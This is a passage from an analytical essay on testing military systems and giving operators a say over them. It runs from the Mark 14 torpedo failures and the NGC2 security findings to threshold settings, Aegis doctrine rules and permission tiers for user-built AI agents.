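The Mark 14 torpedo is the best-known case of operators being right about a defect that experts denied. It was the main torpedo of American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had developed it at Newport, Rhode Island, with a secret magnetic exploder meant to set off the warhead beneath a ship's keel, where an explosion does the most damage. According to *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011), the Bureau fired only two live shots before it began production, and one of them failed. The Bureau tested so little partly because of the price. Each torpedo cost around $10,000, according to a torpedo history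 from the Naval Submarine League, about as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, so few officers wanted to destroy one in a test.

Submarine crews soon reported that torpedoes were passing under ships or hitting them without exploding. In the first weeks of fighting around Luzon, in the Philippines, they fired at least 96 torpedoes in 45 attacks and sank three ships. In late January 1942 the Bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor to inspect. A staff officer who was there recalled that the team's leader had turned a torpedo's gyroscope backwards during an inspection, apparently as a trap. The officer noticed and corrected it, but the team still blamed poor maintenance, poor training and timid captains.

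The Bureau already had some reason to doubt the torpedo. Newport's own tests in October 1941 had suggested that it ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands. Further tests early in 1942 gave the same figure, and the Bureau did not notify the whole submarine force until 29 April.

Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Western Australia, then ran his own test. According to another article from the Naval Submarine League, his crews fired torpedoes from 850 yards into a fishing net in a bay near Albany on 20 June 1942. The torpedoes ran 10 or 11 feet deeper than set. Lockwood risked his career by not asking for the Bureau's specific approval. The Bureau criticised his method, so he repeated the test and got the same result. In August, after the head of the Navy intervened, the Bureau accepted that the torpedoes ran about ten feet too deep.

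Newport had run its own tests, so a television documentary quoted by Matthews cannot be quite right to call this the first controlled test since 1926. But Newport's tests had a serious flaw. Water rushing past a fast torpedo lowers the pressure on parts of its skin. The Mark 14's depth gear measured the pressure at such a point, so it registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down. Newport checked the depth with a recorder that also measured pressure, at a point where the reading was too low by almost the same amount, so the check didn't reveal the error. The recorder would have read correctly in a tank of still water.

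AI developers can easily make the same mistake of testing a system with a tool that shares its faults. Lockwood's net was crude, but it did not share the torpedo's fault. If a developer uses one version of a detector to label the test pictures for the next, a launcher that both versions miss will not count as a miss.

### The split over the magnetic exploder

Correcting the depth did not solve the problem. The magnetic exploder responded to the way a steel ship disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and that disturbance varies with latitude. An exploder that worked in New England waters could therefore go off too early in the Pacific, or not at all. The captain of the submarine Sargo switched his off on his first war patrol and got into considerable trouble for it. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, many other captains left port with the exploder on, as ordered, and switched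 it off once out of sight of land.

On 24 June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to disable the magnetic exploder on their torpedoes. The submarines of the Southwest Pacific command kept using it until December. Their commander in Australia, Rear Admiral Ralph Christy, had worked on the exploder as a young officer, and he forbade his crews to tamper with it. For about six months, whether a submarine used the device depended on which headquarters it belonged to.

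Both admirals led operators, so a rule that operators should decide would not have settled the matter. Christy also had a developer's interest in the answer. His position had some basis, because the exploder did sink some ships. According to the Naval Submarine League history, it may have accounted for a large share of the 1.4 million tons of merchant shipping that American submarines sank up to August 1943.

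With the magnetic exploder off, crews depended on the contact exploder, and the number of duds rose. In July 1943 the Tinosa fired eleven duds under nearly perfect conditions, according to Defense Media Network. Her captain, Lawrence Daspit, kept his last torpedo as evidence. Lockwood, by then in command at Pearl Harbor, ordered tests with dummy warheads and had crews fire live torpedoes at an underwater cliff in Hawaii. On 31 August two torpedoes exploded and the third did not. A diver attached a line to the unexploded warhead so the crew could haul it up and take it apart.

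Investigators found bent guide pins in the torpedo's contact mechanism. The Navy had taken the mechanism from slower torpedoes, and a head-on hit at 46 knots had nearly double the force of one at 33.5. Glancing hits bent the pins less, so a perfectly aimed shot was more likely to be a dud. Lighter parts fixed the problem, and by October the torpedo worked properly, almost two years after the first complaints.

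### What the crews could and could not tell

The crews were right that their torpedoes were failing, but they could not work out why from combat alone. A torpedo that passed under a ship without exploding might have run too deep or had a bad exploder, and each fault hid the next. By June 1942 they had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat. Test shots into a net and at a cliff then revealed more about the causes than all those combat shots had.

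Submariners have also tended to exaggerate their part. The Naval Submarine League history quotes one who wrote, some fifty years later, that the operating forces had solved all three problems without help from Newport or Washington, and calls this an overstatement. The Bureau responded promptly once the cause of the duds was known, although by then the fleet had made its own repairs.

The Mark 14 torpedo is a strong argument for taking complaints from the field seriously, but its defect was unusually easy for operators to notice because the target sailed away when a torpedo failed. The fault was physical and present in every torpedo of the type, so a few inexpensive test shots could reveal it. Many software defects are much harder to see.

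### Next Generation C2

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) has had defects of this less visible kind. It is meant to replace separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with one set of shared data. In 2025 Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division tried it at Fort Carson, Colorado, where they fired 26 howitzer missions alongside crews using the old equipment. Anduril said one team struggled with delays while the other fired "in seconds", according to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg.

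On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the authorizing official for the NGC2 prototype, wrote an internal memo telling the Army to treat the system as "very high risk". He thought an enemy was likely to gain lasting access without anyone noticing. Any authorised user could open any application and any data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also ran applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 still to be examined. Chiulli also complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

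None of these faults would have slowed a howitzer crew. A system without access controls may be more pleasant to use, since nobody is locked out of a screen. Soldiers who praised the system's speed may have been right, but their praise was not evidence about its security.

Anduril replied that the memo described "an outdated snapshot" and that developers had dealt with the concerns as part of their normal work. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, but this statement did not cover applications from other companies. In a later version of the Reuters report, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025), Chiulli's supervisor, Leonel Garciga, says that developers fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

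These replies are plausible, and it is much better to find such faults in a prototype than in a war. But the replies come from people with a stake in the program, and they do not weaken the main point, which is that the faults came to light because a security official looked for them.

Army officials told Axios, in *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), that every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment before it enters the system. When one application behaved oddly during recent tests, monitoring software cut it off until investigators could examine it. In May 2026 the division ran the system on more than 2,500 devices under simulated cyber and electronic attack.

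Soldiers still found many faults that a security scan would miss. An early version made them type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the suppliers to change this, and soldiers can now log in once while other checks run in the background. The complaint was valid, but the commanders could not judge by themselves how many checks it was safe to remove. An enemy who captures a tablet after its owner has logged in may be able to use it. At Fort Irwin in July, some soldiers lost access to parts of the system, and others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets.

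After that exercise, the Army declared NGC2 ready to scale. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, calls it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army press release *Army leaders*. Lawrence (2026) reports in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that some of the hardware had problems in the desert heat. III Armored Corps is receiving only the communications and computing equipment for now and is to get the data and applications later. I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, is to get the whole system.

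On 30 September the Army gave Anduril a further contract, worth $162.8 million at first and up to $1.8 billion over five years (Military Times, *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system*, 2026). Anduril expects to deploy NGC2 across I Corps by the end of 2027 (Defense Daily, *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army's I Corps*). In October the officer in charge of the fielding said the timetable depends on funding (Ceder, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, 2026).

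### Thirty trials without a failure

A few successful exercises are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, even for faults that users would notice. Suppose a system fails at random in one mission out of ten. Its chance of completing 30 missions without a failure is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent, so a clean run of 30 makes a failure rate that high unlikely. But a system that fails at random in one mission out of 20 would still have a clean run of 30 about 21 per cent of the time, so the clean run does not rule out that rate.

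When a system passes every trial, statisticians usually give an upper 95 per cent bound on its failure rate, which is the rate at which the chance of a clean run drops to 5 per cent. For n independent trials, the bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3 divided by n. For 30 trials it is 9.5 per cent, so after 30 perfect missions the true failure rate could still be almost one in ten. If all 26 howitzer missions at Fort Carson went perfectly, the bound would be about 11 per cent. Getting it down to 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a failure, and 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

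Whether a low failure rate matters depends on how often people use the system. If each of Maven's 50,000 users asked a language model one question a day, and one answer in 1,000 contained an invented grid reference, staffs would receive about 50 invented references a day. But a unit that asked 30 questions in a trial would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing none.

The calculation also assumes independent trials, which exercises seldom provide. If a detector examines 3,000 vehicles in one week in one desert, the conditions barely change, so the result counts as far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. The calculation does not apply to security, because it assumes that failures happen at random, whereas an attacker searches for a weakness that 3,000 ordinary missions did not expose.

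Frequent failures are much easier to establish than rare ones. If nine out of ten torpedoes exploded when they should, the chance of eleven duds in a row would be one in 100 billion. The Tinosa's captain could tell that something was wrong without calculating this. By contrast, the prewar test of the magnetic exploder produced one success in two shots, according to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*. That result is consistent with almost any success rate from 1 to 99 per cent.

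### The Pentagon's test office

The argument for independent testers is that collecting better evidence takes time and money, and the people trying to field a system have reasons not to spend either. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after failures including M16 rifle malfunctions in Vietnam. The director must approve the operational test plans of the largest programs and report the results. Soldiers still use the equipment in these tests, but someone who does not answer to the program decides how hard the conditions are and what counts as a failure.

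On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), gives two main reasons. An internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of good systems to the troops. He also expected to save more than $300 million a year. GAO counts a fall from 126 authorised civilian posts, while news reports at the time gave a staff of 94, presumably because some posts were empty.

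Hegseth later put the case for speed more broadly: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some merit, since a unit that waits two years for a perfect system spends those years fighting with the old one, which is also risky. It works best where users can spot faults and developers can fix them quickly, as with a clumsy login screen. It does not work for the Mark 14, where the Navy saved money on testing by shifting the risk to submarine crews.

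Some people doubt that efficiency was the only reason for the cut. Unnamed sources in Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025) linked it to the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome, the President's missile defence project. The timing is consistent with this claim, but it remains unproven.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the office's staff with more programs than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. The end of a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although GAO found that some had finished testing or ended. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staffing had recovered to 45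 posts by September 2025. The office oversees only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a faster acquisition route, and its staff worry that the services may use that route to avoid testing.

GAO relied heavily on the office's remaining staff, who naturally think their work is important, and it identified no defective system that had reached troops because of the cuts. That is only mildly reassuring, since the people most likely to document such a defect have left. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the Pentagon had not given Congress an analysis to justify the reorganisation as of May 2026.

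The office has also removed its annual reports from public view. An official said adversaries could use AI tools to profile American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable, though some of the reports had been public for years. Anyone with a military access card can still read them, so operators have lost less than the outside researchers and journalists who used to check the Pentagon's claims.

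### Who should hold a veto

Even at full strength, the test office could report a problem but not stop a program. Inside Defense's *Army, industry remain tight-lipped about WIN-T cybersecurity problems* reports that the Pentagon's chief tester found "significant" cybersecurity problems in an earlier Army network. The acquisition executive, Frank Kendall, cleared it for full production anyway. III Armored Corps is now replacing its remaining equipment from that network with NGC2. Kendall may have had good reasons, but the decision belonged to the acquirer, and the soldiers could not block it either.

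Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, wants operators' trust to be the "decisive standard" for military AI. Plummer would have Congress require a formal assessment of that trust before a system enters production or operational use. Operators would ask whether the system works on a poor connection, whether it reduces their mental load, whether they can connect it to other systems without an engineering degree, and whether it fails gracefully. Plummer argues that a system without good answers is not trustworthy, however many official approvals it has.

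These questions are well suited to judging whether a system works for its users. They make a good case for giving operators a veto, but a poor one for letting operators' approval outweigh a security finding. NGC2's users could have answered yes to all four without knowing that the system kept no logs. Plummer would have officials weigh trust against cybersecurity and test results, but if trust is decisive, they could still choose a popular system that is insecure.

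Keeping the judgements separate is safer because a good result on one then cannot make up for a failure on another. The operational command should be able to reject a system that does not work for its people, and the authorizing official should be able to reject one that is not secure. The tester should report to both and have the power to insist on an adequate test. A commander might reasonably accept a security risk that falls only on the commander's own unit, but on a shared network the risk also falls on everyone else.

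Several vetoes could easily mean that nothing is ever fielded, but accepting a system for limited uses helps prevent this. A division could use a new tool to plan supply convoys on an isolated network while its developers repair the access controls, and wait for further tests before using it to choose targets. In an emergency, someone senior should be able to override an objection, in writing and for a fixed period, so that it is clear who took the risk. Any approval should list the settings testers used, because a later change may require a new test.

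Operators also need to see the test results before they decide. When the Bureau told crews in January 1942 that an older torpedo ran four feet too deep, the crews set it to run shallower. Newport already had a similar figure for the Mark 14. Passing it on would have given crews a reason to distrust the depth setting months before Lockwood's net test, though it would not have corrected the full error.

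## Say over settings in the field

Testers approve a system with particular settings, which its users usually start changing soon afterwards. Some changes are trivial, such as darkening a map for the night shift. Others give users a different system with the same interface, as when the Pentagon replaced the language model in Maven. Operators should be able to make trivial changes without asking anyone, but few people would let a single unit replace the model, so most disputes are about the settings in between.

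### Six levels of configuration

The table sorts configuration into six levels. The column on who can usually make a change describes common practice with software and will not fit every military system. A prompt is an instruction to a language model. An agent is software that uses such a model to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching files, comparing them and drafting a report.

| Level | What changes | Who can usually change it | Can they undo it? | What needs a new test |
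|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display and alerts | What a person sees or hears, and in what order | Each user | Yes, at once | Whether users still notice urgent alerts |
| Thresholds | How many detections the system reports | A supervisor or system administrator | Yes, for later detections | Misses and false alerts on local data |
| Rules for automatic action | What the system does without asking | The commander, or crew with the commander's approval | The rule, yes; an action it has caused, often not | The new rule together with the existing ones |
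| Data sources | What information the system works from | Administrators, with the data owner's permission | Usually, though copies may remain | Accuracy, delays and who can see the data |
| Workflows and agents built by users | Which steps the software carries out | Anyone with access to the building tool | Usually, if someone knows who has copies | The whole chain of steps |
| Prompts, models and retraining | How the system interprets what it receives | Users for their own prompts; the acquirer or developer for models | Only if someone kept the old version | Every task that depends on the model |

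The levels run roughly from the easiest changes to test to the hardest, but a change that is easy to test can still do great harm. Muting an alert changes only a display setting, but it can mean that nobody hears a missile warning. Retraining a model that sorts requests for spare parts is harder to test, but may do little harm even if the model then sorts them badly.

Restoring a setting does not undo the effects of changing it. If a unit raises a detector's threshold on Monday and restores it on Friday, the detector will work as before, but launchers it missed on Tuesday may have moved. The unit could run the week's video through the detector again if it kept the video. Retraining is harder to reverse because it changes many of the model's internal numbers, so a unit can go back only if someone saved a copy of the old model. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier may have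 withdrawn that version.

### The same detector in two regions

Thresholds are the clearest example of a setting operators have good reasons to change. Suppose, with invented numbers and a different detector from the one in earlier examples, that a detector examines 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them missile launchers. At a strict threshold, it finds 70 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other vehicles. At a loose threshold, it finds 90 per cent and wrongly flags 3 per cent. The table also shows results for the same detector in a region with only 10 launchers.

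| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Threshold | Launchers found | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Strict | 70 | about 50 | 59% |
| 100 | Loose | 90 | 297 | 23% |
| 10 | Strict | 7 | about 50 | 12% |
| 10 | Loose | 9 | about 300 | 3% |

Let p be the share of vehicles that are launchers, r the share of launchers that the detector finds, and f the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are correct is then pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). A developer can estimate r and f from test pictures, although both may change with local terrain. But p depends entirely on the region, so the developer cannot find it by testing at its office.

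In the first region, the loose threshold finds 20 more launchers and adds about 250 false alerts, or roughly 12 for each extra launcher. In the second, it adds the same number of false alerts but finds only two more launchers, so there are 125 false alerts for each. Whether the extra launchers justify the false alerts depends on what happens after an alert. A staff that fears a missile attack might accept 125 per launcher if an analyst looks at each picture for two minutes and dismisses the false ones, but 12 is far too many if a false alert could lead to a strike on a truck full of farm workers.

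Which threshold is better also depends on how many people are available to check alerts and on how the display is set to order them. With 100 launchers, the loose threshold produces 387 alerts, which take almost 13 hours to check at two minutes each. Suppose the staff have eight hours, enough for 240 alerts. If they check alerts in the order they arrive, they will find about 56 launchers, fewer than the 70 they would have found at the strict threshold, whose 120 alerts take only four hours. But if the screen lists the highest scores first, they will check everything the strict threshold would have reported and then some of the rest, and find about 79.

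Choosing settings well takes both local and statistical knowledge. An analyst who knows the area can estimate how many launchers it contains, and may know that trucks carrying drainpipes appear every spring and look like launchers from above. The same analyst may not realise that a detector that finds 90 per cent of launchers can still be wrong in 97 out of 100 alerts. A statistician would see this immediately but would not know about the trucks.

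A unit that understands statistics will also not trust a small test. Suppose a unit tries the detector on local pictures that contain 10 launchers, and the detector finds seven. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 35 to 93 per cent, so the result fits both the strict threshold and the loose one. Ordinary vehicles are much easier to find. In pictures containing 1,000 of them, the strict threshold should produce about five false alerts and the loose one about 30, a clear difference. A unit can therefore measure false alerts fairly well by itself but can barely measure misses. It will tend to choose thresholds that are too strict unless someone gives it figures gathered from many units.

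CSET, the Georgetown research group that studied XVIII Airborne Corps, applies similar reasoning to decision-support systems in general in *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025). The report advises commanders to set when, where and in what context their staff may use such a system, and to prepare forces to adapt its settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change. It adds that commanders should be able to reverse a deployment, and should adjust or end it when changes on the ground would affect the AI's performance. It notes that commanders already issue special instructions that widen or narrow the use of other systems.

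Probasco and colleagues illustrate a setting tied to risk with the Navy's Close-in Weapons System, a last-ditch defence for ships. It can fire by itself, but crews enable this mode only under strict conditions and by a well-known procedure. The report warns that organisations may be tempted to use easy-to-use software for everything, even when it suits only extreme situations. This advice is sensible, though the report does not test whether units that follow it make better decisions. Following it is also demanding for commanders, since the report acknowledges that operators cannot always see when an AI system's performance has declined.

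### How Aegis crews write rules

For decades, the US Navy has let crews decide what a weapon system may do automatically. The Aegis system combines a ship's radar, computers and missiles to defend the ship against threats such as aircraft and anti-ship missiles. Crews control the automation through "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules that a crew member enters at a console, according to *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper (Montgomery, 2019). A rule can refer to an object's position, height, speed and direction, whether it is in the air or on the surface, and how it responds to an electronic signal used to identify friendly craft.

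Before a deployment, the crew finds out what threats are likely in the region and writes general rules and rules for particular threats. They should revise the rules when the ship moves to another region. When the radar detects an object, the system determines what it is likely to be and whether it is hostile. The system can then calculate how to hit the object, choose a weapon and fire, all without human intervention.

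In practice, the Navy requires a person to act before a missile is fired. The crew can write this requirement into the rules, and a physical switch with a key, the Fire Inhibit Switch, disables the missile launchers even if the rules are wrong. In 2003, a Patriot air-defence crew had no comparable barrier in place when it readied a launcher that it did not know, or had forgotten, was set to fire automatically.

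Rules that are sensible separately can be dangerous together. Suppose one officer writes a rule that marks as hostile any aircraft that flies low and fast towards the ship without answering the electronic signal. The officer only wants such aircraft to appear in red. Another officer has already written a rule that makes the system engage hostile objects within a certain range. If a friendly pilot with a broken transponder descends towards the ship, the two rules together would trigger an attack that neither officer intended. With 20 rules that the crew can switch on or off, there are 190 pairs to check and more than a million possible combinations. A crew can't test them all, so it has to test the most dangerous ones and rely on a barrier like the switch for the rest.

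Montgomery reports that Aegis operators did not trust the system enough to let it fire without their permission. They did not fully understand how doctrine statements interacted, and they knew that weather and coastlines could make the radar report objects that were not there or miss real ones. The paper cites only one of its interviews by name, so it is hard to say how common this view is. But the account suggests that people can write doctrine statements themselves and still not know what the statements will do in combination.

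The Navy tries to give crews some of the knowledge they need. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for its ships' manuals, requires them to describe how people can insert rules that adjust the combat system's automatic reactions. The manuals must also explain the system's capabilities and limitations in a form that helps crews develop their own ship's doctrine, including what the system can do when its capabilities are reduced. This is a good division of work because the crew knows the region and the mission, and the people who built and tested the system know where it fails.

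Montgomery argues that keeping a human decision before firing is becoming more dangerous as missiles get faster. The paper opens with a fictional attack on an American destroyer in the South China Sea. The crew has set Aegis to require permission to fire, as is normal in peacetime, and has less than five seconds before the missiles hit. The scenario illustrates the danger well, but it assumes the attack is real. Montgomery also acknowledges that an accidental launch in those waters could look like an attack on China and increase the risk of war.

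The right setting therefore depends on how likely an attack is that day, which the captain and higher headquarters can judge much better than the company that wrote the software. The captain has a strong claim to decide, since the crew would die if the ship reacted too slowly. But many other people would suffer if an accidental launch started a war, so higher headquarters has good reason to limit the captain's choice.

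### Settings that adjust themselves

Software can also change its own settings during use. Researchers who study how people work with machines call automation adaptable if its users adjust it and adaptive if it adjusts itself. An adaptive detector might loosen its threshold when analysts have nothing to do and tighten it when they fall behind.

This would spare analysts a chore when they have least time for it. But the software would be reacting to the length of the queue, and the queue might be long because an enemy had just moved 50 launchers into the area. The detector would then start hiding launchers when they mattered most. The analysts would also find it harder to interpret the alerts. If they received 120 yesterday and 80 today, there might be fewer launchers, or the detector might have become stricter.

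Software that proposes a change and waits for an answer avoids some of these problems. It could show the analysts that they are two hours behind and offer to hide alerts below a certain score, with an estimate of how many launchers they would miss. The analysts, who know why the queue is long, would still make the decision. This works less well when operators have only seconds to respond, as on the destroyer in Montgomery's scenario, where the crew has to choose the setting before the attack.

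### Agents that users build

Some users now build tools instead of only adjusting them. In March 2026 the Pentagon added Agent Designer to GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced that all three million of its personnel could create their own assistants with "absolutely no coding experience needed". DefenseScoop (2026), citing the announcement, reported that the agents can carry out several steps, use different sources of data and be shared with a whole team "for immediate deployment". They run on Google's Gemini, and Google's announcement, *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), describes the tool as being for unclassified work.

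Pentagon workers built more than 103,000 agents in less than five weeks and used them in over 1.1 million sessions, a Pentagon official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). That is about 11 sessions per agent, so many were probably experiments that their makers soon dropped. The figures do not show how well the agents did their jobs.

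Nobody could have tested all 103,000 agents individually. If a specialist spent one hour on each, the review would take about 50 people a full year. Reviewing most of them would also be a waste of time. An agent that one person uses to tidy meeting notes needs no more official review than a personal spreadsheet.

It is better to require a test when an agent is shared, because the people who receive it did not build it and may not know what it leaves out. The Pentagon suggests using agents for tasks such as writing after-action reports, which record what went well and badly in an exercise or operation. Suppose a battalion shares an agent that shortens these reports and tends to drop equipment complaints made by only one soldier. Each report would read well, but the acquirer might never learn that a radio fails in the rain, and operators would lose some of their say over what it acquires next.

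Agents that take many steps are also less reliable than they look. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, a 10-step task has an 82 per cent chance of being entirely right and a 20-step task has a 67 per cent chance. A user who tests each step separately will see few errors and may be surprised by how often the whole task goes wrong.

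In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) suggest giving AI agents in Brazil's armed forces different permissions according to their use. Administrative agents could search and combine non-sensitive data but could not act on operational systems. Operational agents could propose courses of action, which the commander would have to approve, and tactical agents could only give alerts and suggestions. Every instruction would have to come from an authenticated person in the chain of command, and the system would log it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS at the National Defense University, similarly gives more freedom to agents that combine intelligence but requires immediate human approval for choosing or attacking targets.

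These tiers are a reasonable start, though Braga and colleagues have not built or tried the concept they describe. But information moves between tiers. An administrative agent that counts fuel trucks has no access to weapons, but a commander may cancel an attack because the agent miscounted. Whoever sets an agent's permissions needs to know who uses its output as well as what it can access.

User-built agents also lack anything like the Aegis manual, and someone who builds an agent in an afternoon is unlikely to write one. An article in War on the Rocks about autonomous aircraft argues that aircraft manuals and Pentagon policies prepare people only to accept or block the results of fixed rules, not to oversee an agent in other ways. It calls for an "agent manual" that would apply to different machines.

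### What an agent may do alone

Army Cyber Command staff regularly review how independently the command's AI agents may work. The command runs and defends the Army's part of the military network and attacks adversaries' networks. Its agent program began in April 2026 with a few roles, such as data engineer, and the command has since mapped out a full defensive team of agents, MeriTalk (2026) reports from a conference on 12 October. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the command's leader, said that staff watch the agents and decide "daily and weekly" which tasks the agents can do alone and which a person should check. For now, a human is involved in all of the work.

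Operators are well placed to do this kind of configuration because they see the agents' work every day, know which mistakes would be serious, and can extend an agent's freedom one task at a time. An agent might begin by listing suspicious logins, then gain permission to close a stolen account, and only much later gain permission to disconnect part of the network.

Eubank said that people retrain the agents when necessary and gradually give them more autonomy as they prove themselves. But if an agent does 300 tasks without an error and the staff then retrain it to handle a new kind of attack, those successes are weaker evidence of how the changed agent will perform. An agent that the staff retrain every week may never build up enough of a record to justify letting it work alone on anything important. The staff could save some old tasks and test each new version on them, though an agent that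 does well on old attacks may still fail on a new one.

The command has not published error rates or the standard an agent must meet. Daily decisions can also drift toward giving agents more tasks, because staff who are short of time have a reason to add one and few people would propose taking one away before something has gone wrong. If each permission expired on a fixed date, someone would have to make the case for it again.

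Project Griffin, an Army program to develop automatic responses to cyberattacks, would have more of the decision made in advance through settings. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that the system would respond "within prescribed parameters of a human operator". He expected two companies to receive awards that week, so operators had not yet used the system. Their influence will depend on what the parameters cover. Setting a limit on how many computers the system may disconnect would give operators real control, while choosing between "low" and "high" protection would leave most decisions to the developer.

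### Commander's intent as a setting

Annett and Giordano want to extend this idea to whole operations. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, they repeat their point that software narrows the options before a human approves a strike, for example by positioning forces. They add that requiring approval for every earlier step would make the software too slow to be useful. They propose putting the commander's intent into the system beforehand, as constraints and weightings that shape every automated decision.

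The proposed mechanism is a kind of filter. A(f) stands for the behaviour an agent would produce by itself, sorted by how quickly it changes. Slow components include the mission's aims and policy limits, and fast ones include reactions to sudden events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each component, much as an equaliser raises the bass and lowers the treble. The result, S(f), is what the agent actually does. Commanders would preserve the slow components and allow more or less of the fast ones, depending on the risk.

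The comparison with sound is appealing but incomplete. Engineers can measure the frequencies in a sound, but nobody has shown how to assign a frequency to a decision to move a battalion. Speed is also a poor guide to what a commander should suppress, because a mistaken belief about where the enemy is can last for weeks, and the rules of engagement may require a sudden halt. The article reports no trial of the approach.

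A small change in an ordinary weight can change what planning software recommends. Suppose the software compares two routes. Route A takes four hours and uses 10 tonnes of fuel, and Route B takes six hours and uses five tonnes. If the staff set an hour as equal to two tonnes of fuel, A totals 18 tonnes and B totals 17, so the software recommends B, which has the lower total. If they set an hour as equal to three tonnes, A totals 22 and B totals 23, so it recommends A. A commander who says "move fast, but save fuel" has not chosen between these settings, so somebody on the staff or at the software company will have to.

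Weights are also the wrong tool for preventing something a commander never wants. If crossing a civilian area only adds a penalty to a route's score, a large enough time saving will outweigh it. A rule that excludes the area prevents the crossing however much time it would save, but it may leave the planner with no route, and then a person has to decide.

Encoding commanders' intent would give them more influence over the early decisions that worry Annett and Giordano, but only if they see what each weight does. Before an operation, the staff could show the commander several plans produced by changing one setting and ask which comes closest to the intent. This resembles the simulations in Devitt's advance control directive. The process would take time, and the commander's answers might not hold after the first day of fighting.

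### Changes that meet elsewhere

Local changes are hardest to judge when they interact with changes made by other units. Suppose two brigades use the detector described above, and each has 100 launchers among the 10,000 vehicles in its area. One brigade chooses the strict threshold and sends 120 alerts to the division, while the other chooses the loose threshold and sends 387. Each may have chosen well for its own purposes, but an officer at the division who sees only the alerts will think the second area holds about three times as many launchers, and may send aircraft to the wrong place.

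Separate changes can also combine into a failure that nobody planned for. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, from the American security think tank CNAS, illustrates this with the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Moisture from a leaking seal shut down two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, but someone had left a valve closed, which blocked their water. A repair tag for another system covered the light that showed the valve's position, and operators took eight minutes to find the problem. The closed valve was in effect a wrong setting, and the staff could easily have corrected it if they had known about it.

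CNAS argues that such accidents become inevitable over time in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. That may be too pessimistic for a planning tool, where a staff has hours to notice something odd. The argument is more convincing for automatic rules that trigger one another within seconds.

Units need not all have the same settings, because variety can limit failures here as it does with drones. If a central office raises the threshold for every unit and misjudges the effect, every unit will miss launchers on the same day. If ten units choose their own thresholds, some will probably still see the launchers. The variety helps only if units compare what they find, which requires knowing each other's settings.

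Changing settings in the field causes more trouble when no one records the changes. A unit may change a threshold during a busy night, forget about it and hand over to its successor a month later. The new staff, unaware of the change, will think the detector itself is bad, or good. An investigator who wants to know why nobody saw a launcher will not be able to tell whether the model missed it or someone had hidden the alert by changing a setting. The Navy faced a similar problem when captains quietly switched off the Mark 14 torpedo's magnetic exploder at sea, because the official settings no longer matched the torpedoes they had fired.

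### Ranges, records and a way back

Armed forces can prevent much of this harm without taking settings away from operators. Testers could measure a detector at several thresholds and approve a range for each use. A unit might then, without asking anyone, use any threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 to warn convoys, but only 0.85 or above to help choose targets. It would need permission to go outside these ranges, except in an emergency, when it could make a change that expired after a day unless a senior officer renewed it.

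Threshold ranges have to be set for each version of the model, even if the screen looks the same. After retraining, a score of 0.8 may no longer mean what it did, and a threshold that was safe before may let through twice as many false alerts.

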